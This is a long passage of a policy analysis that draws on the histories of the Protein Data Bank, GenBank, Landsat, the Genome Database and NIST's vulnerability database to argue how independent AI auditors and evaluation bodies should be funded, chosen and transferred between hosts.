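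The PDB also relies on companies, since drug firms deposit structures and use the archive every day. But anyone can download a drug company's structure and check it against the measurements, whereas few people can see DualChem's questions. CAISSI's own chemists could audit a sample of the questions, and the centre could publish its agreement with Scale, including who owns the questions and whether Meta's staff can see them.

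### A clearinghouse for audits

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a way to stop companies from choosing their own auditors. Congress would create a federal clearinghouse to accredit auditing firms against minimum standards. AI companies that opted in would pay fees into a common fund. The clearinghouse would assign auditors to these companies and pay the auditors from the fund.

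Assigning auditors, rather than letting clients choose them, removes the financial penalty for a critical report. Suppose a firm earns $2 million from each audit, and a harsh report lowers its chance of getting the same client next year from 90% to 50%. The harsh report then costs the firm an expected $800,000. If a clearinghouse assigns the work, the client doesn't decide who gets next year's audit, so the firm doesn't lose this money by angering the client.

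Experience with scientific databases supports this part of the plan. Researchers who deposit structures in the PDB and entrants in the CASP prediction contest accept judgements from experts they didn't choose. The clearinghouse could assign cases to qualified firms by lottery, which would also prevent its staff from sending easy cases to their friends.

The record on voluntary fees is less encouraging, since company contributions did little to support Swiss-Prot or TAIR. The Linguistic Data Consortium has relied on fees for three decades, but its members get data that non-members usually can't use. A company that joins the clearinghouse would get a more credible audit, which is valuable to the company only if it expects to do well.

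Companies could also leave after a bad result. If six companies paid equal fees and one left, the fund would lose a sixth of its income. Asking members to commit for five years and pay in advance would reduce this risk, and making membership a condition of government contracts would reduce it further.

The Federation of American Scientists favours private auditors partly because it expects federal agencies to become less independent, citing two Supreme Court decisions. Under *Loper Bright* (2024), judges no longer have to accept an agency's reading of an unclear law. *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to dismiss the heads of agencies that Congress had made independent. But the clearinghouse would also be under direct government oversight, so an administration could pressure auditors by changing the accreditation standards.

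The clearinghouse would also have its own interests, since it would set the standards, collect the money and assign the work. The wwPDB's advisory committee is a useful model. Outside scientists could review a sample of assignments each year and publish their findings. State governments or foreign testing institutes could nominate some of these reviewers.

### Licensed verifiers

In June 2026 two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would instead have the government license private auditors, called independent verification organisations. Any developer with revenue above $500 million that builds the most advanced models would have to hire one within a year and every six months after that.

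To get a licence, a verifier would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry, disclose its funding sources and explain how it would test for catastrophic risks. The director of the federal testing centre would revoke the licence if the verifier lost its independence, failed to follow its plan, or approved models that turned out to be unsafe. Developers would have to give the verifier access to their staff, systems and unredacted records.

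In July the sponsors turned this part of the draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It went to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill would require verifiers only for companies that have revenue above $5 billion and have spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Trahan. Other large developers would need only a yearly audit of whether they had followed their own safety rules.

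| | Clearinghouse | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The clearinghouse | The developer, from licensed firms | The developer, from licensed firms |
| Who pays | Companies, through a common fund | The developer | The developer |
| Who approves auditors | The clearinghouse | Director of the federal testing centre | A new under secretary of commerce |
| Extra check on independence | Assignment of audits | Disclosure of funding | Yearly report to Congress on the verifiers' independence |

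Both versions leave the choice of verifier to the developer. A licence sets a minimum standard, but a developer can still look for the most lenient verifier that meets it. With six developers and three verifiers, each verifier would have two clients on average, and losing one would cost it half its income. The threat of losing its licence would discourage leniency, but probably less strongly than the threat of losing a client would encourage it, because officials would usually need clear evidence of failure before acting.

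The July bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), has two useful safeguards against this pressure. It would bar developers from making payment for the yearly audit depend on its results. It would also require verifiers to send their risk assessments to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't ask for changes to the finished report before officials saw it.

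Fathom, a group that supports the bill, argues that testing methods will improve faster with competing verifiers than with a single government test written into law. The speed matters because, as *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) reports, AI systems are changing faster than the methods for testing them. The PDB's centres also compete, but only on their websites. They use the same checks, so a laboratory gains nothing by choosing one centre over another. Verifiers could compete in a similar way if each had to run a common set of tests and could then add its own.

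OpenAI has endorsed the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026). A company may sincerely want outside checks or prefer one national rule to several state ones, so the endorsement isn't a reason to oppose the bill. But under the bill, OpenAI would choose and pay its own verifier.

Pressure from the government is harder to deal with, because one official would control the licences. An administration could renew the licences of lenient firms and create difficulties for critical ones. The yearly report to Congress would help, because it would come from the Government Accountability Office, which doesn't answer to the president. The June draft would also let state attorneys general receive the verifiers' reports. This is a little like having PDB centres in several countries, because a federal official couldn't suppress a report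 that several states already had.

The June draft would also give the testing centre some financial protection. It would authorise $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, though Congress would still have to approve the spending. The centre could also charge verifiers and large developers fees, up to the cost of its work, and spend that money without waiting for Congress to approve it. But the whole scheme would end after three years unless Congress renewed it, whereas each award to the PDB's US centre lasts five years.

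Neither version would create a public archive. The June draft would exempt the verifiers' reports from freedom of information requests, and the centre would publish only summaries combining the findings of many audits. The July bill would require companies to publish their own risk assessments in machine-readable form, but on their own websites, much as Celera did with its human genome data. As with the state laws, requiring a shared archive would take little extra work.

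*The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) calls the FRONTIER Act a meaningful step but argues that oversight will start too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. The measurements behind the fabricated C3b structure show the value of such records. An auditor who arrives six months after an AI test would also need the original logs.

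By December 2026, Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, and Obernolte was no longer formally a sponsor. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two rival bills. The MONITOR Act also relies on private verifiers, but would require government approval before a company could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government testers inside the companies. This would free the testers from commercial pressure but expose them to more political pressure, so the bill would need stronger guarantees that they could publish. None of the three would override stricter state laws, so states could still require their own audits if federal officials lost interest.

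Meanwhile, AI companies are choosing auditors without any of these rules. Six companies signed a voluntary White House accord in September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). They have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The firms they pick will gain experience and contacts that could make them hard to replace. Each company could reduce this problem now by publishing its auditor's name, fee and other AI clients, and by letting the auditor publish its findings without the company's approval.

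## Moving a database to a new agency or host

Public databases have changed hosts successfully, although any organisation that does a job for years becomes hard to replace. GenBank moved in 1992 and the PDB in 1999, and both kept working throughout. The Genome Database had three hosts between 1998 and 2003 and closed in 2008. Landsat, the US government's satellite programme, spent more than a decade with a private company that charged about 20 times the programme's early price for images.

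### GenBank, 1992

For its first ten years, GenBank belonged to the National Institute of General Medical Sciences, an NIH institute that paid contractors to run it. The engineering firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman distributed the data and helped users until 1987, when IntelliGenetics took over. Los Alamos National Laboratory collected the sequences and designed the database as a subcontractor to both firms. Congress created NCBI in 1988 for this kind of work, so the NIH moved GenBank there when the second contract ended, on 1 October 1992.

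*GenBank Transition Provides Continuity* (Rapp, 1992) reports that NCBI had prepared for two years with the old sponsor and IntelliGenetics. Researchers noticed little on the day of the move. They still sent their sequences to Los Alamos, which now processed them for NCBI under an agreement between the NIH and the Department of Energy. IntelliGenetics still supplied the free program they used to prepare submissions, and the standard file format stayed the same. NCBI's first big change required no work from depositors, because indexers at the National Library of Medicine began looking for sequences in more than 3,600 journals.

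Los Alamos, the old host, and NCBI, the new one, worked together for about ten months. By August 1993 NCBI could process submissions itself, and the two separated. NCBI kept the name GenBank. Los Alamos kept its staff and used Department of Energy money to start a rival, the Genome Sequence DataBase, according to the department's newsletter, Human Genome News (1993).

American taxpayers were then paying for two overlapping databases of DNA sequences. Researchers lost little, because both databases exchanged data daily with the European and Japanese ones. *Managing Genome Sequence Data* (Human Genome News, 1994) reports that all four held the same sequences, each in its own format. By 1994 the new database had moved to a research centre in Santa Fe, and it didn't last. NCBI had trained its own staff before it lost the most experienced people in the field.

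### The Protein Data Bank, 1998–1999

The PDB moved because its host lost a competition. In June 1996 NSF announced a four-year award to Brookhaven National Laboratory. Abola, Manning and colleagues (1996) described in *The Protein Data Bank* how Brookhaven would replace the archive with a more sophisticated one, 3DB, which they expected to keep running there. Less than 28 months after the award, NSF and its partner agencies chose RCSB to run the PDB instead.

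RCSB was a group of three institutions. Rutgers University would check new structures, the San Diego Supercomputer Center (SDSC) would distribute the data, and NIST would look after the master archive. According to SDSC's *Rutgers, UC San Diego, and NIST Win Grant* (1998), experts in crystallography, computer science and databases had judged the bid through a site visit and an advisory panel. *The PDB has a new home*, by RCSB's Berman, Gilliland and Bourne, describes the award as a cooperative agreement. NSF asked the group for a detailed plan of the move.

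Berman, Westbrook and colleagues (1998), in *Transition Plan*, listed what Brookhaven had to supply and when each item arrived. RCSB's award began on 1 October 1998, and it had most of the list within a month:

| Item | Received |
|---|---|
| Lists of subscribers, licence holders and planned mirror sites (outside copies of the archive) | 16 October |
| Access to the software for submitting and processing structures | 19 October |
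| Tape copy of all files used in submission and processing | 22 October |
| Copies of every official notice ever signed | 22 October, previous three years only and incomplete |
| Written procedures, including where to find each depositor's letters and corrections | 29 October |
| Paper records and old computer media | Planned for September 1999 |

The structures were easy to transfer because they took up only 4.3 gigabytes. Letters and corrections were harder to transfer but just as necessary, since a new curator might need them to understand why an entry looked odd. RCSB also had to offer every licence holder a new agreement, which let them get the data from either host until the move was over.

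The plan did not transfer any of Brookhaven's staff. RCSB trained its own people at a workshop in October and had them practise on real submissions from November. European and NCBI staff were due to review the results. RCSB could also draw on the experience of its director, Helen Berman, who had helped to found the PDB in 1971.

On 27 January 1999, RCSB began processing all new structures, while Brookhaven finished those it had already received. RCSB's *PDB Newsletter Number 1* (1999) told users that both websites would stay open, with the same weekly releases, and that entries would keep their four-character codes. After five months of shared work, Brookhaven stopped on 30 June, and RCSB took over completely the next day. RCSB described this as three months early, although the plan's end date was 31 October, four months later.

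Many outside sites had copied the archive automatically for years, and rearranging its folders would have broken their programs. RCSB therefore kept a copy in the old arrangement, according to its *PDB Newsletter Number 2* (1999), and visitors to Brookhaven's web address went straight to the new site.

SDSC's *RCSB Assumes Full Responsibility for Protein Data Bank July 1* (1999) reports that RCSB finished new entries within a few days, when they had previously taken months. The comparison is a little unfair to Brookhaven, because RCSB started with an empty queue and Brookhaven kept the backlog. But RCSB kept up with new submissions, which it could not have done with poor software.

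### Brookhaven's side

In Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Protein Data Bank Quarterly Newsletter* (1999), Joel Sussman, who led the PDB there, responded to the loss of the database by wishing RCSB well and thanking 18 staff by name. He also listed their recent achievements. The share of new entries whose depositors asked Brookhaven to delay release had fallen in a year from well over 75% to about 20%. More than half of new X-ray structures came with their measurements, up from a quarter four years before. Users could reach the PDB through 17 mirror sites in 13 countries.

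The newsletter also reprinted a letter by Morten Kjeldgaard, a Danish crystallographer, who thought that Brookhaven had improved greatly under Sussman and that the decision had surprised many colleagues, especially outside the United States. Some of them felt that the Americans were doing as they liked because they paid the bills. He also worried that RCSB's proposal offered much to people who search databases but included little about depositing structures or maintaining the archive.

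But Kjeldgaard admitted that Brookhaven had been reluctant to modernise its file format and hadn't dealt publicly with many bookkeeping errors. Some depositors also disliked its checking software, which sent them long lists of supposed errors that were often caused by faults in the program. A new host can fix problems like these more easily because it has no old decisions to defend.

The European Bioinformatics Institute replied that NSF had required the winner to cooperate with the institute, so Europe had some protection. Kjeldgaard wanted more, and argued that other countries should help pay for the archive if they wanted a say in running it. The worldwide partnership of 2003 partly met his demand, five years after the US agencies had chosen a host on their own.

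### The Genome Database

The Genome Database recorded where genes lay on the human chromosomes. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private foundation, set it up at Johns Hopkins University to take over data from a library of gene maps at Yale.

*GDB to Cease Operations* (Human Genome News, January 1998) announced that the database would close by 31 July. The Department of Energy, its main funder, wanted to spend the money on the sequencing phase of the Human Genome Project. This was reasonable, because a complete sequence would show the exact position of genes that the database's maps placed only roughly. Oak Ridge National Laboratory was to keep a copy online, with no further updates.

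The plan then changed repeatedly. In October a notice from the DNA Data Bank of Japan (DDBJ, 1998) said that the project had ceased operations but that users would have access until 31 January 1999, to allow a smooth move to Oak Ridge. In November Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children opened its own copy, at a cost of about $100,000 a year, and said it was considering taking over the whole database (SickKids, 1998). DDBJ's *Continuation of the GDB project* said that curators would stay at Johns Hopkins while the main copy moved to Toronto. But in February 1999 *GDB Mapping Database Operations Restored* (Human Genome News, 1999) reported that the hospital had also taken over collection and curation, with money from an anonymous source.

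A laboratory could easily have concluded that nobody wanted its new data. The Department of Energy helped to pay for both the Genome Database and the PDB. The PDB's funders chose a new host before setting a date for the old one to stop, but the department set that date for the Genome Database before there was a new host, and one turned up by luck.

Much of that luck was due to Jamie Cuticchia, who had started working on the database at Johns Hopkins in 1992 and now ran the hospital's bioinformatics programme. He found money from IBM and Oracle as well as the anonymous donor. By July 1999 the hospital was preparing to run the database on an IBM supercomputer, according to SickKids' *The Hospital for Sick Children to host worldwide genome database on IBM Supercomputer* (1999).

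In autumn 2001 the hospital locked Cuticchia out of his office and then dismissed him, accusing him and his colleagues of illegally transferring the database's web address to a non-profit company in Maryland. Cuticchia replied that the transfer was part of a legitimate plan to raise money by charging companies for copies that combined the data with their own, while keeping access free for academics. *Sick Kids Fires Top Genomics Scientist*, published by the Canadian Association of University Teachers, gives both claims but mostly Cuticchia's version, and the association exists to defend academics. It's hard to say who was right. A clear agreement in 1999 about who owned the address would probably have prevented the dispute.

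RTI International, a research institute in North Carolina, took over the Genome Database (GDB) in 2003. An archived home page from 2004 still invited researchers to submit data and described GDB as the official worldwide database for annotating the human genome. RTI closed it in the summer of 2008. Six months later, a programmer who maintained free software for biologists found that the site's address no longer worked and had seen only conflicting reports about why. Lapp (2009) confirmed the closure in the exchange *GDB Dead?*. The software could no longer fetch data from the site, and readers could no longer look up the page for any gene that a paper cited by its GDB code.

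### Landsat

NASA launched the first Landsat satellite in 1972, and the US Geological Survey sold the images for little more than the cost of copying them. By about 1980, a digital image cost roughly $200. President Carter decided in 1979 that the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which already ran the weather satellites, should operate Landsat and prepare it for private ownership. NOAA took over in 1983 and charged about $650.

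The Land Remote-Sensing Commercialization Act of 1984 let the government hand Landsat to a company. The government chose EOSAT, a joint venture of Hughes Aircraft and RCA, which took over in 1985 with the exclusive right to sell new images. The price of an image eventually reached about $4,400. These images were more detailed than the early ones, but a researcher who wanted ten of them to track the loss of a forest now had to pay $44,000 instead of $2,000. EOSAT also stopped buyers from sharing their copies. Many university researchers switched to coarser images from weather satellites or gave up.

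The private market never became large enough to pay for new satellites. The government had promised $250 million towards two, then delayed the money and agreed to support only one. In 1989 NOAA ran out of funds to operate the existing satellites and nearly had them switched off. The new satellite, Landsat 6, failed to reach orbit in 1993.

Congress had already repealed the 1984 Act in 1992 and returned the programme to government, though EOSAT and its successor kept operating the older satellites until 2001. NASA launched Landsat 7 in 1999, and the Geological Survey sold its images for about $600 each. In 2008 the Survey decided to give away the whole archive.

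| Period | Seller | Approximate price of a digital image |
|---|---|---|
| Around 1980 | US Geological Survey | $200 |
| 1983–1985 | NOAA | $650 |
| 1985 to late 1990s | EOSAT and its successor | Up to $4,400 |
| 1999–2008 | US Geological Survey | $600 |
| Since late 2008 | US Geological Survey | Free |

Charging for images had turned away most users and recovered only a tiny part of the government's costs. The survey sold the most images in 2001, about 25,000. In the first full year of free access, users downloaded more than a million. At $600 each, 25,000 images would have brought in $15 million, while the next satellite, Landsat 8, cost about $850 million.

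The Geological Survey kept the national archive in South Dakota throughout, so the old images survived. But EOSAT collected new images mainly where it expected to find customers, which left gaps over much of the world in the late 1980s and 1990s. The survey has since recovered millions of images from receiving stations in other countries, but it can't recover images that nobody took. A testing body leaves the same kind of gap if it skips an AI model because no client will pay for the test and the developer later withdraws the model.

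### What the successful transfers had in common

| | GenBank | PDB | Genome Database | Landsat (1985) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for the move | Congress had created a centre for the work | The old host lost a competition | The main funder withdrew | The government wanted a private operator |
| New host chosen before the old one had to stop | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Old and new hosts working together | 10 months | 5 months | About 3 months | Little or none |
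| Main loss | Experienced staff | Brookhaven's plans and some goodwill abroad | Stable funding, then the website | Affordable access and many images |

In both successful transfers, public money funded the old and new hosts at the same time. That gave the old host a reason to cooperate, and NSF or the NIH could settle any disagreement. Nobody had that authority over the Genome Database after the Department of Energy withdrew.

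Los Alamos and Brookhaven also kept doing work that their successors weren't ready to take over, so the new host could fail at one task without stopping the whole service. For example, if RCSB's submission software hadn't worked in January 1999, depositors could have continued to use Brookhaven's.

The parts of the database that people used directly were the last to change. File formats, entry codes and names stayed the same while a different organisation took over. Landsat also kept its name, but EOSAT changed the price and the sharing rules, which mattered far more to users.

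Four cases can't prove much. GenBank and the PDB were growing quickly and had several agencies that wanted them to succeed, whereas the Genome Database held gene maps, which the human genome sequence was making less useful. Even a perfect handoff might not have kept the Genome Database going, but it would still have been worthwhile, because Oak Ridge could have kept the last version online with every code still working.

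### Competition for the host's role

A host that can lose its contract has a reason to listen to complaints. The 1998 competition led to a submission system built on a modern file format that Brookhaven had been slow to adopt. SDSC reports that RCSB expanded its services without more funding. The threat of competition may have helped even before Brookhaven lost. Brookhaven improved most in its last few years as host, after it had to bid to keep that role in 1995, though better web software and Sussman's leadership could equally explain the improvement.

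Competition is expensive, however, when it changes the host. RCSB's first award averaged $2 million a year. If Brookhaven cost about as much to run, paying both for the nine months from October 1998 to June 1999 would have cost an extra $1.5 million, or 15% of RCSB's five-year award. The PDB would lose that share of every award if its host changed at each renewal. With one change in 25 years, it would lose 3% of its funding over that period.

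Staff suffer more than the accounts show. Skilled curators may look for other jobs as a competition approaches, even if their employer is likely to win. Short awards also discourage long projects. Brookhaven had only about two years to work on 3DB after announcing it, and the agencies' decision made most of the plan pointless.

Competitive bidding can also fail to create competition for the part of the work that most needs it. When the NIH last put the GenBank contract out to bid, all three serious proposals named Los Alamos as the subcontractor for handling submissions, according to Human Genome News. The companies competed to distribute the data, but Los Alamos, which had built the database, would have kept handling submissions whoever won. This protected the data from disruption but put little competitive pressure on Los Alamos.

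The PDB's later history suggests that a funder can have a good host even if it seldom opens the role to competition. RCSB has run the US centre for more than 25 years, and its current funding lasts until 2029, as *Updated resources for exploring experimentally-determined PDB structures and Computed Structure Models* notes. It has had to justify each renewal to outside reviewers, and centres in Europe and Asia could do much of its work.

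For an AI testing platform, a full competition for the hosting contract every ten years, with a serious outside review after five, seems about right. The funder should be able to hold the competition earlier if the review goes badly. It should announce the winner at least a year before the old contract ends and, if the host changes, pay the outgoing host to help with the move.

Hidden tests add a risk that the PDB never had. The losing host's staff know the questions, and AI companies would be obvious employers for them. A secrecy agreement still binds people who leave, but it's hard to enforce against someone who only remembers what a test was like. The platform would be wise to replace the most exposed questions after a change of host. At the earlier estimate, replacing 100 of them would cost $400,000.

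### What an AI testing body should be able to hand over

Brookhaven could deliver almost everything within a month because it owned its files and few of them were confidential. A testing body might find that its contracts, its suppliers or the law prevent it from passing on what it has, so it should remove these obstacles before anyone plans a move. This matters more because some governments are already shifting AI testing towards security agencies.

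| Item | What could prevent the handover | What to arrange in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Test sets, with answer keys and scoring programs | A contractor owns the questions | A right to transfer them to any successor |
| Secrecy agreements | They name only the original agency | A clause that lets a successor take them over |
| Access to models | The developer agreed to deal with one agency | Consent to a successor, on the same terms |
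| Logs of every test | Custom formats, missing settings or new secrecy rules | A standard format and a full copy elsewhere |
| Staff with security clearance | They can't or won't move | Temporary transfers and trained deputies |

**Test sets** should come with a record of which answers the old host corrected, which questions it dropped and who has seen each question. Without knowing who has seen the questions, nobody can judge whether a sudden jump in scores comes from better models or a leak. The new host should also count what it receives. In January 1999, Brookhaven's newsletter gave the PDB's total as 9,179 structures and RCSB's gave it as 9,176. Both printed the same breakdown by type, which adds up to 9,179, so RCSB had probably made a typing error. Comparing hash codes for every file would show whether a difference like this came from missing files or a mistake in the reported total.

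A testing body may have hundreds of **secrecy agreements** with question writers, reviewers, contractors and developers. RCSB had to send new licences to every existing holder, but it was under little pressure because the PDB's data were already public. If a testing body had to renegotiate its agreements during a move, one large developer could delay the process or ask for better terms. A transfer clause is easy to add when the parties first sign.

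**Access to models** is the hardest thing for a new host to replace. A developer may have agreed to let a measurement agency test an unreleased model, but not an intelligence agency with an interest in using it. Developers should know from the start which kinds of successor host their agreement covers, and the evaluation body should keep its own copies of any models it can legally download. For other models, there should be a period when the old and new hosts can both access the same version of each one.

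That overlap also lets them check the new host's work. Suppose both hosts run the same model on the same 500 questions, and it scores 80% with the old host and 77% with the new one. If 25 answers went from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right, the gap is about two and a half times its standard error. The two hosts probably differ in their software or settings, and they should find the difference before the new host publishes anything. Otherwise readers might think the model got worse when only the host changed.

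Logs need identifiers that don't depend on who runs the tests. The PDB's codes never included Brookhaven's name, so none of them changed when the database left Brookhaven in 1999. The US testing centre has changed its name since it opened, and any code or web address based on the original name would look out of date. The body should register its public web address in the name of the government or a foundation, so that no host or director can take it when they leave. If a security agency takes over, it may classify new logs, but the agreement should keep existing public logs public.

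**Cleared staff** are difficult to transfer because a clearance depends on having a job that needs it, and a new employer may take months to approve someone. Los Alamos solved a similar problem for GenBank by doing the work for NCBI until NCBI's own people were ready. A testing body could similarly lend its specialists to its successor for a year. It also needs at least two people who can run each sensitive test, so it never depends on one person as heavily as the Genome Database did on Cuticchia.

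The body should rehearse this once a year by giving a partner institute the full package for one old test and asking it to reproduce a published score. If the partner fails, the staff who wrote the test will probably still be there to explain what is missing.

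## Backlogs, shutdowns and deleted databases

A handover package is useful only if somebody wants to take over the work. Several public databases closed before anyone took them over, and one has stayed open but fallen further behind. The cases below have four main causes: the loss of all funding, more work than the staff could do, a change of political priorities, and a private owner that lost interest. A safeguard against one may not protect against another.

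### Budgets cut to zero

The US Geological Survey ran the National Biological Information Infrastructure, a website where researchers could search environmental data, species names and information on the spread of diseases. *Budget Cuts Shutter Biodiversity Program* (Zielinska, 2012) reports that the site's budget fell from $7 million in 2010 to nothing in 2012. The site closed on 15 January 2012, which surprised many of the institutions that relied on it.

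Other government agencies had supplied the information and probably still had most of it, but researchers could no longer search it all in one place. The Survey was trying to build an archive. The programme's deputy director, Michael McDermott, warned that even if it succeeded, the information would be harder to find.

The National Guideline Clearinghouse cost much less. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, part of the US health department, opened it in 1998 with the American Medical Association and a group of health insurers. It offered free summaries of guidelines for treating patients, and accepted only guidelines that met its standards of evidence. According to Healthcare Dive (2018), it had about 200,000 visitors a month and a budget of $1.2 million, or 50 cents per visitor. That was about 0.4% of the agency's $334 million appropriation. (Healthcare Dive gives 3.5%, apparently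 with the decimal point in the wrong place.)

The agency closed the site on 16 July 2018 and blamed a lack of money. The clearinghouse drew on a trust fund due to expire in 2019, and its contract with ECRI, the non-profit that had run the site from the start, ended in 2018. There had been little sign of trouble. AAFP's *AHRQ* (2018), a news report for family doctors, notes that the agency had added ratings of each guideline's trustworthiness only eight months earlier.

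Users had about 12 weeks' warning, which was long enough to save the content but not to find a new public host. Jessup (2018), in *National Guidelines Clearinghouse being DISCONTINUED*, told nursing students in Wisconsin about the closure on 26 April. Fred Trotter, who ran a health data company, copied the complete guidelines and put them on GitHub, a website for sharing software, according to The Hospitalist. The agency kept its own archive on a network drive that the public couldn't reach. ECRI planned a new version that would be free for organisations that write guidelines but carry a fee for everybody else. Doctors could still read the old guidelines for free in Trotter's copy, but it would become less reliable each year as medical evidence changed.

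### A database that fell behind

When somebody finds a security flaw in software, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives it an identifier, such as CVE-2017-0144, and publishes a short record. NIST's National Vulnerability Database copies the record within about an hour. Analysts then add a severity score, the type of flaw, references and a machine-readable list of affected products, which software can compare with what an organisation has installed. The CVE list is therefore close to an archival database, while NIST's is curated.

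NIST's analysts generally kept up until February 2024. The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST’s Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) attributes the backlog that followed to a lapsed contract. The analysts worked for a contractor under a scheme reserved for small businesses. A larger company bought the contractor in 2021, and by July 2022 NIST's managers knew that it couldn't compete for the next contract. They hadn't replaced it when the old contract lapsed 19 months later, and curation almost stopped. NIST awarded a new contract in May 2024, but the new analysts weren't fully trained until November.

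Funding fell at the same time. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects US government and other important networks, paid nearly $3.8 million in fiscal year 2023, about half the database's funding, and nothing the next year. The inspector general criticises the division chief for being unwilling to ask for more. NIST disputes this, saying that the division did ask, that the budget for NIST's laboratories had fallen by about $20 million, and that NIST found one-off sums of $2.285 million in 2024 and $2 million in 2025. Those sums left the database about $1.5 million short of CISA's old contribution in 2024 and $1.8 million short in 2025.

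In May 2024 NIST promised to clear the backlog by the end of September. At the start of June the backlog held about 13,000 flaws, so NIST needed to process about 6,200 a month, including 3,250 from the backlog and the rest from new arrivals. It has never processed more than 5,000 in a month. Even a fully trained team doing nothing else could have processed only about 5,300, so NIST could not have kept its promise. By the end of 2025 the backlog had passed 27,000.

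CISA had meanwhile started a similar service, using the same contractor. NIST could have copied CISA's additions, but its software lacked a metadata field to show who had done the work. NIST didn't finish fixing this until March 2025, which delayed thousands of records. The two agencies repeated each other's work at least 21,000 times, which cost NIST about $200,000. That is small compared with a budget of over $7 million a year, so better coordination alone would not have cleared the backlog.

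Analysts also spent time rescoring flaws that already had a severity score. The inspector general had specialists score 69 flaws, with two people scoring each one separately, and the two scores matched exactly for only eight flaws (12%). The test was strict, because a difference in any of the ratings behind a score counted as disagreement. NIST also said its own analysts train for months and check one another's work. Still, the result is a good reason to doubt that rescoring is worth the $800,000 NIST could save over two years by mostly stopping it.

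On 15 April 2026 NIST began adding details only to the flaws that could do the most widespread harm, though it still lists every flaw. It now usually accepts severity scores from others. It moved all waiting flaws from before 1 March into a category called "Not Scheduled". According to NIST (2026), submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. Although its analysts processed nearly 42,000 flaws in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, "our ability to keep up is just not there," NIST's Harold Booth told a conference that day, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

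Choosing priorities openly is better than missing another deadline, but people who use less common software now have to email NIST to ask for a flaw to be analysed, or analyse it themselves. NIST might have made this choice two years earlier if it had compared the number of flaws it could analyse with the number coming in before it promised to catch up.

### AI-found flaws

AI tools have since made flaws much quicker to find. In May 2026 the inspector general projected that the year's total would pass 60,000. *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) reports more than 67,000 by mid-September and a forecast of 96,000 for the whole year. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the total had already passed 100,000 by 18 November. If both counts cover the same records, about 16,000 flaws a month arrived that autumn, twice the average for earlier in the year. At their record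 2025 pace, NIST's analysts could curate at most 42% of the 2026 flaws.

Some of the reported flaws don't exist. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* that the software company JFrog examined 55 flaws from a single source on GitHub and found that AI had invented 54 of them, yet they had reached NIST's database. NIST copies new records automatically, so they appear quickly, but false ones get in before an analyst has looked at them. The PDB checks structures before releasing them, but NIST could not do the same for 16,000 flaws every month, and waiting would leave people unaware of real flaws that attackers might already be using.

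AI could also help with curation. The analysts spend most of their time identifying affected products, and a language model could draft lists of these products for a person to check. It is less clear that AI would make severity scores more consistent. When the inspector general's staff repeated their scoring test with an AI model, they found about as much disagreement as before.

So far the government has mostly made plans. In August NIST published 30 questions about how to rebuild the database with more automation, with replies due by 13 October, according to *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (Poireault, 2026). One reply, *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI* by Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek, proposed four structural changes to the whole CVE system. The government has also announced Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate the handling of flaws found by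 AI. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts said the programme's promises were overblown, though it could help organisations decide what to fix first.

### One day's notice for the CVE list

The CVE list nearly lost its funding in 2025. MITRE, a non-profit that runs the programme for CISA, warned on Tuesday 15 April that government support would lapse the next day. CISA extended the contract late that night, according to Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025). It could act quickly because the $57.8 million contract already included an option to continue until March 2026, as The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE* (2025) explains. NIST had no such option in 2024 and took about three months to award a new contract.

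Some members of the CVE programme's board responded by setting up the CVE Foundation, a non-profit meant to make the programme independent, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Throws Lifeline to CVE Program with Last-Minute Contract Extension*. The European Union opened its own vulnerability database in May 2025, after planning it for some time. But that database relies on CVE identifiers, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads* points out, so it would probably have struggled too if the US list had stopped.

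The institute notes that the US government has always been the programme's only funder and proposes a global catalogue that several countries would pay for. CISA argued in September 2025 that the programme belongs with the agency because private hosts would have conflicts of interest. That is a fair objection to private hosts, but it doesn't rule out shared funding. The PDB has shared funding and no commercial host.

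CISA and MITRE have since renegotiated their contract to remove the expiry date that caused the panic. Unnamed sources cited in *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (Brumfield, 2026) say the programme now seems to have a protected line in CISA's budget. Supporters in Congress want a firmer guarantee. *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a plan to write CISA's role into law through the 2027 defence bill.

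Officials warned in August that rigid rules could make it harder for the programme to adapt (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*). Congress could avoid this by modelling its rules on the 1988 law that created GenBank's host. That law lists the centre's tasks and leaves the methods to its staff.

### The billion-dollar disasters

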